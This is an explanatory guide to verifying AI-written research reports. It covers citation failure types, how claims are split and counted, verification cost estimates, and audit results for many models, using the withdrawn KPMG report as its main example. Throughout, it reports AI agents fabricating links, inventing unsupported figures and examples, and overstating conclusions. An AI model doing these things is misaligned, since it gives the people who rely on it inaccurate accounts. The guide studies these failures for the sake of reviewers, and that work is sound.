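# Checking AI-Written Research Reports: Claim Density, Verification Costs and What to Check First

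## What a reviewer of an AI-written report has to check

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and writes a long report with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) dates Google's to late 2024 and OpenAI's to February 2025. Several other companies now offer one. A single report can contain dozens or hundreds of factual claims, many with a link or footnote. An editor, manager or client deciding whether to rely on the report can seldom open every source, so they have to choose which claims to check and judge how much a partial check can establish.

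A report that KPMG withdrew in June 2026 had several kinds of citation error. The consulting firm had published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI* in October 2025. It covered customer service, particularly the use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. All 45 citations were in one chapter of short case studies, arranged by country. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* checks each one and finds that five accurately pointed to a real source, 28 had a wrong title, author or date but resembled a real source closely enough for a match, and 12 were too vague to trace. Some of the errors were odd for a person to make. For example, City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* noted that a Surrey blogger's post about Transport for London was credited to Transport for London itself.

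GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and faulty references, and its article ends with an invitation to try the product, so it had an interest in finding problems. But independent evidence comes from UBS, the NHS, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, which all told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026). KPMG removed the report and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. It is still unconfirmed how much of the report an AI system wrote, and which system, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

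Wrong titles got most of the attention, but they are the lesser problem. GPTZero also had an expert judge whether each traceable source supported the claim it stood behind. Its reference-checking tool searches the web and academic databases to see whether a cited work exists, as Fortune (2026) described it, and that is a different question. Matching the two sets of verdicts gives these counts:

| Reference | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it | Total |
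|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Garbled but traceable | 11 | 5 | 12 | 28 |
| Too vague to trace | – | – | – | 12 |

Only one of the five correct references fully supported its claim, while 11 of the garbled ones did. The numbers are small, and some of the labels are debatable. For example, the expert marked down a Mercedes-Benz source partly because a human researcher would be unlikely to pick such a poor one, which doesn't affect whether the source supports the claim. Even so, a reviewer who checked only whether the references were real would have learned very little about the claims.

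### How a deep research agent produces a report

In the simplest design, the agent has three possible actions, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. It can send a query to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets; fetch a page, which returns the text; or stop. A language model chooses each action in turn, collects a pool of documents, and then writes the report from that pool and the user's question.

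Commercial systems often split the work among several models. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that a lead agent in Claude Research plans a strategy and launches sub-agents that search in parallel. The sub-agents condense what they find and pass it to the lead agent, according to a passage by Anthropic's engineers that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. After the research ends, a separate citation agent checks the report against the documents to find where citations belong, according to a summary by the software company ZenML. A system designed this way can write a sentence before linking it to a source.

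Errors can enter at every stage, beginning with the plan. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for full-time jobs and an agent that plans a search for jobs of any kind. Every claim in the resulting report could be correct and well sourced, and the report would still answer the wrong question. The reviewer has to reread the original request to catch this error, because checking claims one at a time will not reveal it.

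During the search, the agent may take a claim from a snippet without opening the page, and so miss a date or qualification further down. Sometimes it can't open the page. In one set of 100 browsing tasks that Yu and colleagues logged, barriers against automated access blocked the agent at 392 of 4,666 steps.

Zhan and colleagues found that AI agents drew mostly on pages they retrieved early, even when later pages were more relevant. Agents also favoured evidence that many pages repeated. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small clusters of similar passages and 74% of the large ones. The gap is modest, but it appeared in all six agents tested. It matters for accuracy because an error often appears on many more pages than its correction.

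The reviewer next has to check the notes behind the report. The annotation guidelines in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describe a system in which each research sub-agent writes a one-page note with its own numbered references, and a writer model then extracts or paraphrases from the notes. A sentence in the report can therefore be two paraphrases away from the page it cites. Source 3 in one note is also a different page from source 3 in another, so the reference lists have to be merged correctly. The writer model may even draw only on a source's title.

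An agent can also base later work on a mistake in an early note. Zhan and colleagues traced such chains of errors and found that, for Google's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the run. However, each of the five agents whose plans were visible based fewer than 2% of its planned steps on an earlier error, even though the researchers had picked questions that provoke mistakes.

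An agent is most likely to invent material when it writes the report. If the outline calls for a figure or an example and the documents contain none, the model fills the gap from patterns learned in training. Yu and colleagues, using a language model as judge, found such unsupported material in 80 of 100 reports from one agent framework and 25 of 100 from another, whose more common fault was drifting from the assignment. GPTZero suspects that a research tool at KPMG, instructed to find companies using agentic AI, similarly added agentic AI to cases that had none. This fits the expert's objection to nine of the 14 unsupported citations, which was that the source contained nothing about AI agents or described no agentic behaviour.

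Finally, the agent can attach the wrong citation to a sound claim. To distinguish this from invention, Zhan and colleagues first compare the claim with the documents it cites. If those do not support it, they search everything else the agent retrieved. If they find support there, the agent cited the wrong page, and correcting the footnote fixes the problem. Otherwise, the claim has no basis in the agent's research. A reviewer who has only the finished report can do the first step but usually not the second, because the report leaves out the pages that the agent read but did not cite. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues more broadly that current research agents leave no record of which passage led to which claim. Without that record, the reviewer has to work out the link by reading.

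### Claims, density, accuracy and coverage

A checkable claim is a statement that evidence could show to be right or wrong, such as "JR East joined the MaaS Alliance" but not "Customer experience is entering an exciting new era." A sentence can contain several checkable claims or none, so word counts and footnote counts are poor guides to how much checking a report needs. Claim density is the number of checkable claims per 1,000 words. A 6,000-word report with 150 checkable claims has a density of 25.

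A supported claim is one that its cited source states or directly implies. Two percentages build on this:

- Citation accuracy is the share of cited claims that their cited sources support.
- Citation coverage is the share of checkable claims that carry a citation.

Citation accuracy and coverage don't mean much unless they are read together. A writer can raise citation accuracy to 100% by deleting the footnote from every claim its source doesn't support, but this lowers coverage and leaves the doubtful claims in the text. Adding a loosely related link after every sentence gives perfect coverage but poor accuracy. The measured percentages vary a good deal between systems.

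### How a claim and its citation can fail

The failures below run from the easiest to see to the hardest.

1. The link is dead or the reference is fabricated. A fabricated citation refers to a page or work that never existed. A dead link is weaker evidence of trouble, since real pages disappear all the time, and GPTZero leaves dead addresses out of its definition of an AI-made citation for that reason. Opening the link exposes the problem in seconds. References without links, like KPMG's, can take much longer. Researchers have not always looked for this failure: *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* observes that earlier benchmarks tested whether sources supported claims but did not verify that the cited addresses existed.

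2. The page exists but is off topic. One KPMG footnote, to an article in Fast Company Middle East, seems to have landed two paragraphs too late, so that a source meant for one passage stood behind another. The headline is usually enough to give this away.

3. The page is on topic but does not support the claim. KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story about the Dutch telecoms company KPN as evidence of AI agents at work. The story does feature "agents", but they are human employees. In another case study, KPMG had the Austrian electricity company Verbund using AI agents to manage household appliances and car charging. The nearest source is a press release about Verbund's venture arm investing in a Swedish start-up, Qurrent, with no mention of either. *From Fluent to Verifiable* gives a chemistry example, in which the AI system ChemCrow attributed reaction conditions to papers that had used different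 catalysts or starting materials. The right names appear on the page in all of these cases, and a reviewer who skims for keywords will pass them. Only a comparison of the exact claim with the exact passage will do.

4. The source supports the claim but is itself wrong. KPMG reported that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, and gave "KPMG research" as the source. The firm's own survey of chief executives, released the same month, put what looks like the same figure at 71%. Trade publications had meanwhile repeated the 55%. A later report that cites one of those articles will survive any comparison of claim with source. GPTZero allows that the discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, but a reviewer who saw only the trade article would have no reason to go looking for one. Academic sources carry the same risk in a different form. A paper's result may depend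 on a weak baseline or on selection from many attempts, two of the weaknesses that Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, list for machine-written manuscripts, and an accurate citation passes the weakness on.

5. The claim has no citation. Outside the footnoted chapter, KPMG wrote that the airline Emirates had a mobile chatbot called Sara that could change passengers' flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot assistant from 2023 and cannot alter bookings. The missing footnote is easy to notice, but the error behind it is not, because there is no page to open. Software is of limited help here, since citation checkers typically skip sentences without a citation marker, as *DEER* (2025) explains. Some of these claims do have a source, cited a few sentences earlier, and the method in *DEER* traces them back to it and then tests whether it supports them.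 For the rest, the reviewer has to find evidence from scratch.

The order reflects how hard the failures are to see, which has little to do with how much harm they cause. A dead link behind a true, minor detail does the reader no harm, but an uncited figure can make the whole report unreliable if the recommendation depends on it.

### Supported claims and true claims

Whether a cited source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. For example, page 42 of KPMG's report describes Sara, Emirates' robot assistant, as a chatbot that can change flights. If a new report repeats that description and cites the page, the source supports the claim, but the claim is false. If the new report instead correctly describes Sara as a robot assistant that Emirates introduced in 2023, and cites the same page, the claim is true, but the source contradicts it.

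A false claim has to be removed, even though its footnote gives no hint of that, while a true claim can stay once it has a better source. Most methods for checking citations, by hand or by software, test whether the source supports the claim, because a reviewer can settle that by reading the cited page. Finding out whether the claim is true may require a second source, an expert or a phone call to the company concerned. The companies and public bodies that KPMG wrote about told the Financial Times themselves that KPMG had got them wrong. A reviewer who reports that "the citations check out" should therefore tell whoever relies on the review that this means the sources support the claims, not that the claims are true.

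### A running example

The example used from here on is an invented report with 200 checkable claims. Of these, 160 have a citation and 40 do not, so its citation coverage is 80%. The citations lead to 60 different sources. The reviewer does not know the report's citation accuracy or how many of the 40 uncited claims are false. The verification budget, which is the time or money available for checking one report, is four hours. Spread evenly over the claims, that leaves 72 seconds each to open a page, find the passage and decide whether it supports the claim.

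## Counting the claims and estimating the cost of a full check

The invented report has 200 checkable claims, but another reviewer could count 100 or 700 in the same text, depending mostly on how finely they divide each sentence. That choice also changes the error rate, so reviewers have to make it before they estimate how long a full check would take.

### Whole sentences and atomic claims

An atomic claim states a single fact. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, give the example of a sentence from an AI-written biography of Ylona Garcia, which lists three television programmes she has appeared in. They split it into eight atomic claims and compared each with Wikipedia:

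| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Garcia has been on several television programmes | Supported |
| Garcia was in *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| Garcia was in *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
| That programme is a TV show | Irrelevant |
| Garcia was in *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
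| That programme is a TV show | Irrelevant |

The two "irrelevant" claims only matter if Garcia was in the programmes, and Wikipedia did not support that.

If a reviewer counts the whole sentence as one claim, it fails and the error rate is 100%. Splitting it into eight atomic claims, two of them unsupported, lowers the rate to 25%, and dropping the two irrelevant claims raises it to 33%. The amount of checking varies much less than these rates, because a single reliable list of Garcia's television work would be enough to check all three appearances, and hardly anyone would look up whether *ASAP* is a TV show. With the atomic claims listed, though, the author can see which two programmes to delete and which one to keep.

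A rough conversion between the two units is possible. If each atomic claim has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, a sentence containing k of them has at least one error with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 5% of facts are wrong and each sentence contains four facts, 18.5% of sentences contain an error, assuming errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, as they did in the Garcia sentence, which lowers the share. Even so, a report with errors in 5% of its facts can be much worse than one with errors in 10% of its sentences.

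### FActScore and what later work changed

Min and colleagues borrowed the idea of short content units from research on summaries, and others had already split long sentences to verify them. FActScore turned this into a procedure that many later projects copied. The researchers asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. A language model drafted a list of atomic facts from each biography, and human annotators corrected it, splitting 18% of the model's facts further and merging 34%. A second group of annotators then compared each fact with Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, with every fact weighted equally.

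ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 facts in 7.9 sentences and about 155 words. Counting each sentence as one claim gives 51 claims per 1,000 words, while counting each fact gives 225. In 40% of the sentences, some facts were supported and others were not.

Biographies are easy to split into claims because most of their sentences state plain facts about one person. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 300 chatbot answers to patients' medical questions and compared it with VeriScore and a new method of its own. VeriScore keeps only verifiable claims and leaves out opinions and suggestions (*VeriFastScore*, 2025). All three methods were applied to the same answers, and the same software compared the resulting claims with medical texts.

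| Splitting method | Claims per answer | Share of claims supported | Valid claims in three answers checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 45% | 14 of 75 |
| MedScore | 13.6 | 63% | 28 of 39 |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 65% | 9 of 10 |

Three answers is a tiny sample, and the researchers were testing their own product, but the examples are convincing. According to one answer, the doctors might recommend a specialist if the tests were rare or uncommon. The FActScore method turned the condition into a claim, "The tests are rare", and dropped it from the recommendation to see a specialist. VeriScore made the opposite mistake and found no claims in 44 of the 300 answers. Research reports are also full of conditional statements, especially in forecasts and recommendations, so a reviewer who splits them into separate claims needs to keep the conditions attached.

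Splitting a text into separate facts can also hide errors in how those facts are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with paragraphs that combine facts about different people who share a name. Each atomic fact in such a biography may be true of someone, even though no single person fits them all. The remedy was to group the facts by person and compare each group with one person's page. A market report that blends figures from two similarly named companies needs the same treatment.

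Whether splitting claims more finely improves verdicts depends on the claim and the evidence. In tests of an automatic checker, *CREDENCE* (2026) found that splitting raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on claims that were already atomic, but by 25.8 points on complex scientific ones. One reason appears in the error analysis of *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), where a checker tended to pass multi-part statements after finding evidence for only some of the parts. But *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting helps when each part has its own matching evidence, and can make no difference or do harm when the evidence is coarse. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a test set of claims from AI-written research reports. They went back to whole sentences to avoid errors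 from bad splitting, and failed a sentence if any part of it failed.

A human reviewer can reasonably use claims of a size between the two, splitting a sentence only if its parts rely on different sources or if one part could be wrong while the others still matter. The 200 claims in the running example are this size.

A language model can draft the list of claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a hand check of 410 machine-extracted claims, in which one misstated the original and 13 made no sense out of context. *VetScore* (2026) found problems in 11 of 120 passages, mostly minor. FActScore did far worse on the medical answers, using instructions written for biographies. It's worth comparing a page of the draft list with the report before relying on the rest.

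### Claims whose citation stands elsewhere

Writers seldom repeat a footnote after every sentence, so a claim without one may still have a source. The benchmark *DEER* sorts claims into six types by where their source is. The examples are adapted from *DEER*, and the last column applies the types to human review.

| Type | Source | Example | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cited in the sentence | Layered solar cells exceed 45% efficiency (with a footnote) | Opens the source |
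| B | Cited elsewhere in the same section | This increase comes from layering different materials | Finds the sentence with the footnote, then opens the source |
| C | Cited in an earlier section | The higher efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | The same, further back |
| D | None needed: recap or signpost | This paper reviewed recent advances in solar technology | Usually skips it |
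| E | None needed: common knowledge or the author's own result | Photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy | Usually skips it |
| F | Needed but missing | These panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | Searches for evidence |

*DEER* sends only types A to C to its checking software. A human reviewer also needs to check type F, because a specific assertion with no source could be invented. In its instructions, *DEER* warns against classifying a report's conclusions as type E, because they are specific claims that need evidence.

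Back-tracking is the step that finds the source for types B and C. A language model first identifies which earlier sentences the claim depends on. In the type B example, "this increase" points back to the sentence about 45% efficiency. The software then collects the citations from those sentences and adds any that the claim has itself:

candidate sources = the claim's own citations + the citations of the sentences it depends on

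These papers are only candidate sources. A paper that reports 46% efficiency in a laboratory supports the type A claim, which gives the figure, but it may not explain what caused the increase. If it doesn't, the type B claim, which gives the cause, is unsupported.

Annotators went through two reports by hand and found 728 claims. In the reports the researchers analysed, 37.5% of the type A to C claims had no citation of their own. If the same share applied to the 160 cited claims in the running example, 100 would have their own footnote and 60 would depend on one elsewhere. A reviewer who counted only claims with their own footnote would put citation coverage at 50% instead of 80%.

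In a test on 131 claims, about 71% of the citations that back-tracking picked were right, and it found 74% of the right ones. Collecting every citation in a wide window around the claim found 93% of the right ones, but only 56% of the citations collected were right. So a person does best to follow references in the wording first, such as "this increase" or "these panels", and to try the neighbouring footnotes only if that fails.

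A reviewer can follow the annotators' procedure in a spreadsheet. The annotators numbered every paragraph and sentence, extracted the claims one sentence at a time, and replaced each pronoun with the name it stood for. Next to each claim, they recorded its type and the position of its citation. A reviewer who also adds a column for each claim's source can sort the list by it.

### The cost formula

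The time for a full check is the sum, over all claims, of the time to find the passage, read it and judge it, minus what the reviewer saves when claims share a source:

total time = Σ (find + read + judge) − time saved on shared sources

Checking the 200 claims at six minutes each, with no sharing, takes 1,200 minutes, or 20 hours. The reviewer has four hours, which is enough to check 40 claims.

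Suppose the reviewer spends two of the six minutes opening the source and getting to know it. The 160 cited claims lead to 60 sources, so a reviewer working source by source could skip this step 100 times. That would save 200 minutes and bring the total down to 16 hours 40 minutes. In four hours, the reviewer could check about 50 claims instead of 40.

The table varies both assumptions. In every row, a third of the time per claim is spent opening the source and getting to know it.

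| Minutes per claim | No shared sources | 60 sources | 20 sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 hours | 5.6 hours | 5.1 hours |
| 6 | 20 hours | 16.7 hours | 15.3 hours |
| 15 | 50 hours | 41.7 hours | 38.3 hours |
| 30 | 100 hours | 83.3 hours | 76.7 hours |

Checking is faster when claims share sources, but the time spent on each claim matters far more. Even with 60 sources, the whole list can be checked in four hours only if each claim takes less than about 86 seconds.

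The average also hides how much checking times vary. The 40 uncited claims have no page to open, and at 20 minutes each they would raise the total from 20 hours to more than 29. If instead just ten of the 200 claims took two hours each, those ten would need as much time as the original estimate for the whole report, and the total would reach 39 hours.

### How long people take

The measured times come from research projects that paid people to label claims. They don't cover newspaper fact-checkers or law-review cite-checkers, who may work to different standards, so a reviewer should treat them only as a rough range.

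FActScore is near the fast end. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour, and each biography cost $4 to check, which implies 10 to 16 minutes per biography. An average biography had 26 to 41 facts, depending on the AI system, so each fact took roughly 15 to 35 seconds. Conditions were close to ideal, because the annotators started with a list of facts and had one obvious place to look. They also checked three biographies of the same person together to save time, which is the kind of saving the sharing term in the formula represents.

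Checking the claims in *DeepFact* took much longer. Experts spent more than 400 hours on 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including later rounds in which they reviewed verdicts from AI agents. On the main part of the test set, the first round took 65.5% of the experts' time. If that share held throughout, a first verdict took about 17 minutes. At that rate, checking the running example would take about 57 hours and cost about $1,700 at the project's average pay of about $30 an hour.

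That is probably too high for an ordinary report, because the researchers chose claims that were important or likely to be wrong, and the experts had to consult the wider literature instead of only the cited page. On the other hand, the experts still made many mistakes, even though they were working in their own specialities. In a pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across technical sources. Even a slight mismatch of expertise slowed people down. For example, a specialist in one branch of language-model research needed more time to check a report on another.

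When the experts returned to claims in the first review round, they spent a little over half as much time per claim as they had originally. In the later rounds, they spent about 30% as much. By then they knew the reports and had an agent's reasoning to judge, so a second reviewer who is new to the report is unlikely to save as much time.

Judging a report's quality is a different job from checking its claims, and a much quicker one. In *DEER*, experts took an average of an hour and a half to give a report an overall rating. If those reports were as dense with claims as the two that annotators counted by hand, that would leave about 15 seconds per claim. An expert's 90-minute review is therefore weak evidence that anyone checked the claims.

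The range from 15 seconds to several hours is too wide for planning. A reader can get a better estimate by timing how long it takes to check ten claims from the report, including a few without citations, and putting the result into the formula.

### Cheap to write, expensive to check

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, compared the cost of generating an article with the cost of having an AI agent fact-check it. They had seven models write misinformation articles on subjects such as health and finance, and estimated what an agent with web search spent on checking each one. These are the averages for four of the models and for all seven:

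| Model that wrote the article | Generating (US cents) | Fact-checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 to 1 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 to 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 to 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 to 1 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 to 1 |

The ratios above 100 to 1 are mostly due to very cheap writing. Between the top and bottom models in the table, generation costs differ by a factor of 33 and checking costs by only 1.4. Web searches, which a model doesn't need to invent an article, made up about two thirds of the checking cost.

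*VEX-Bench* studies misinformation articles, not research reports. An agent that searches for hours before writing a report costs much more to run, so the ratio of checking cost to writing cost may well be lower for research reports. The figures also leave out human labour. At $30 an hour, the 20-hour check in the running example would cost $600.

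## How often citations fail in AI-written reports

The invented report has 160 cited claims. Between 9 and 98 of them would lack support in the cited source, depending on which published audit a reviewer relies on. The low figure comes from an audit in which people read the sources, and the high one from an audit in which software graded reports written by GPT-5 Mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Much of this gap comes from how the auditors counted, though AI systems also differ in how well they cite.

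### How a citation audit works

Many audits use steps similar to those in *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a collection of 100 research questions for testing agents:

1. A language model lists every statement in the report that has a citation, together with the web address. If several statements give the same fact from the same page, it keeps only one.
2. Software downloads the text of each page.
3. An LLM judge, which is a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim, compares the statement with the page and answers yes or no.

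In a good audit, people also label some of the same pairs so that the auditors can see how often the judge is right.

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, calculates citation accuracy from two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites, and the other marks which sources support it.

citation accuracy = cells marked in both grids ÷ cells marked in the citation grid

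In the researchers' worked example, four of an answer's seven citations lead to a supporting source, so its citation accuracy is 57%. The support grid has ten marks, so the system also missed six correct citations. When two people labelled 100 pairs by hand, their labels had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's, which the researchers call moderate agreement.

### Dead and fabricated links

Checking whether a link works doesn't require a judge. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tested the links that ten AI systems gave when answering the *DeepResearch Bench* questions. They requested each address and, if it failed, looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they counted the link as a real page that had gone offline, and if not, as fabricated.

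| System | Links per question | Not working | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 3 to 24 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Across all ten systems, 5% to 18% of links did not work and 3% to 13% were fabricated. At these rates, a report from Google's agent would contain about 21 dead links, and one from OpenAI's would contain about four.

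The archive is incomplete, so some pages counted as fabricated may have existed and were never saved. But Rao and colleagues did not count a page as dead if it blocked automated visitors, and a few of those pages may have been gone. They regard their rates as lower bounds, although the fabrication rate could be too high or too low.

The share of links that fail also varies by subject. In a second test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 answered expert-written questions from 32 fields and gave 168,021 links, of which 8.2% did not work. The rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, the rate was 4% in mathematics and 17% in medicine. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

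### Whether the sources support the claims

Most links work, and most lead to a page on the right topic, but support is much less reliable. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents on a set of 130 questions. They tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the specific claim. These are eight of the models:

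| Model | Link works | On topic | Supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open weights) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

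Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2.

In other audits, the citation accuracy of 2025 systems ranged from below 40% to above 90%. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked public AI search and research products 303 questions and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Citation accuracy was 79% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 72% for You.com's, 62% for Microsoft Copilot's and 58% for Perplexity's. For Gemini's, their table gives 50% and their text gives 40%. Rao and colleagues report much higher early results from *DeepResearch Bench*, between 78% and 94%. They also cite DRACO, a 2026 benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

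In medicine, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026). Other medical evaluations assess readers' impressions of the writing, which can't substitute for an error rate. For example, *Deep Research Agents*, an article on medical uses, describes a test by Ong and colleagues in which OpenAI's agent wrote a literature review that non-experts could hardly distinguish from a human's.

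The lowest failure rate comes from a manual check in *DEER*, in which two subject experts compared 100 randomly chosen claims with their sources. They found support for 82 claims and no support for five, and could not open or process the sources for the other 13. The failure rate is therefore 6% of the 87 claims they could check, or 18% of all 100 if the 13 unreadable sources would also have failed. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five failures.

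In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether statements were true, rather than whether the cited sources supported them. Their software searched the web for evidence on every checkable statement, cited or not, in 900 reports from nine commercial systems, and labelled each one right, wrong or unknown. Manus, the most accurate system, had 82.3% of its statements labelled right. The remaining 17.7% includes statements labelled unknown because the software found too little evidence, so it isn't an error rate.

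### Models from the second half of 2026

The most recent audit looks for overstatement, which a simple test of support can miss. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, extracted about seven main conclusions from each report. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence and another searched for limits and contradictions. A judge scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful to the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). One report stated that a technique for training models on data held by separate institutions "fundamentally resolves" the differences between their data, but the sources showed that it only reduces the problem.

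The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. These are the shares on their largest set of questions:

| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% |

A person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower. The shares also cover only conclusions, where overstatement is most likely, so a reviewer shouldn't apply them to every date and figure in a report.

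Some newer models are very good at citing exact passages. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed their clinical claims with citations whose quotes matched the source word for word. Claude Opus 5 did this for 98% of its claims, Gemini 3.8 Flash for all of them, and the older GPT-4.1 mini for 34%. A matching quote proves that the words are in the source, but someone still has to decide whether they support the claim. That takes much less time when the passage is already marked.

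### Why the figures disagree

The largest differences come from how each study treats partial support. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge label a citation "partial" if the source backs only one component of the claim. Onweller and colleagues used only pass and fail, and failed a citation if its facts were contradicted, absent or uncertain.

Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, show how much the choice matters. Their judge gave 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. They published the average score and the share with full support, and subtracting the average from that share gives the share with no support:

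| Deep research system | Claim–source pairs per report | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 117 | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| OpenAI | 109 | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Gemini | 78 | 55% | 36% | 9% |
| Perplexity | 25 | 56% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's agent ranks first and Gemini's last when only full support counts, but they swap places when partial support also counts, with Gemini's at 91% and OpenAI's at 78%.

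Some scores also penalise missing citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, AI-Q, an open-source research system from Nvidia, scored 88% for citation precision, which grades the citations that are present. It scored 65% for citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that are adequately cited. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored below 5 out of 100 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely attached sources to their claims. One of them, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, still had the best score for factual accuracy of the three agents compared.

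The failure rate also depends on the unit being checked, just as the number of claims did. Wu and colleagues' 30% refers to single statements. Across the seven models they tested, 50% to 90% of whole responses were not fully supported. The rate is higher for whole responses because one unsupported statement is enough to fail the response. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) cites a study by Xu and colleagues that used a finer unit, dividing text into 98,020 atomic claims, and found about 11% insufficiently supported.

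Auditors also have to decide which citation belongs to which sentence. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues apply it to all the uncited sentences before it. If the writer meant it only for the last sentence, the others may fail unfairly. Onweller and colleagues also judge each source separately, so a sentence that needs two sources for its two halves could fail twice. *DEER* checks whether all the sources for a claim support it together, so sentences that combine evidence are less likely to fail.

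Cut-off pages are another possible cause. For the on-topic test, Onweller and colleagues shortened each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They do not mention a cut for the support test. If they made one there too, the judge would have failed claims whose evidence came after the cut, most often in long documents.

Leaving out pages behind paywalls can make citations look more accurate than they are. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded about 15% of web addresses because their software could not read them. If the same share of GPT-5's citations were unreadable and none of those supported its claims, its citation accuracy would fall from 79% to 67%.

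#### Mistakes by the judge

An LLM judge can make a good report look bad by rejecting supported claims. *DEER* adopted a cheap judge setting for large-scale use that agreed with the human labels on 77% of the readable claims, or 67 of 87. People found only five of the 87 claims (6%) unsupported, so at least 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes must have been supported claims that it marked as unsupported. The judge would therefore have reported that between 17% and 29% of the claims lacked support.

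A more expensive model may not solve this. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on a deliberately hard set of citations, of which 18% supported their claims. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge rejects good citations or accepts bad ones. The margins of error overlapped, so the test did not show that any judge was better than the others.

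#### Questions and products

Harder or more slanted questions probably lead to more failures. More than half of the questions in *DeepTRACE* concern public controversies, and some assume an answer, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. But the questions cannot explain all the differences between studies. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from *DeepResearch Bench* and still found that citations supported claims far less often than in that benchmark's early results, although they tested different models.

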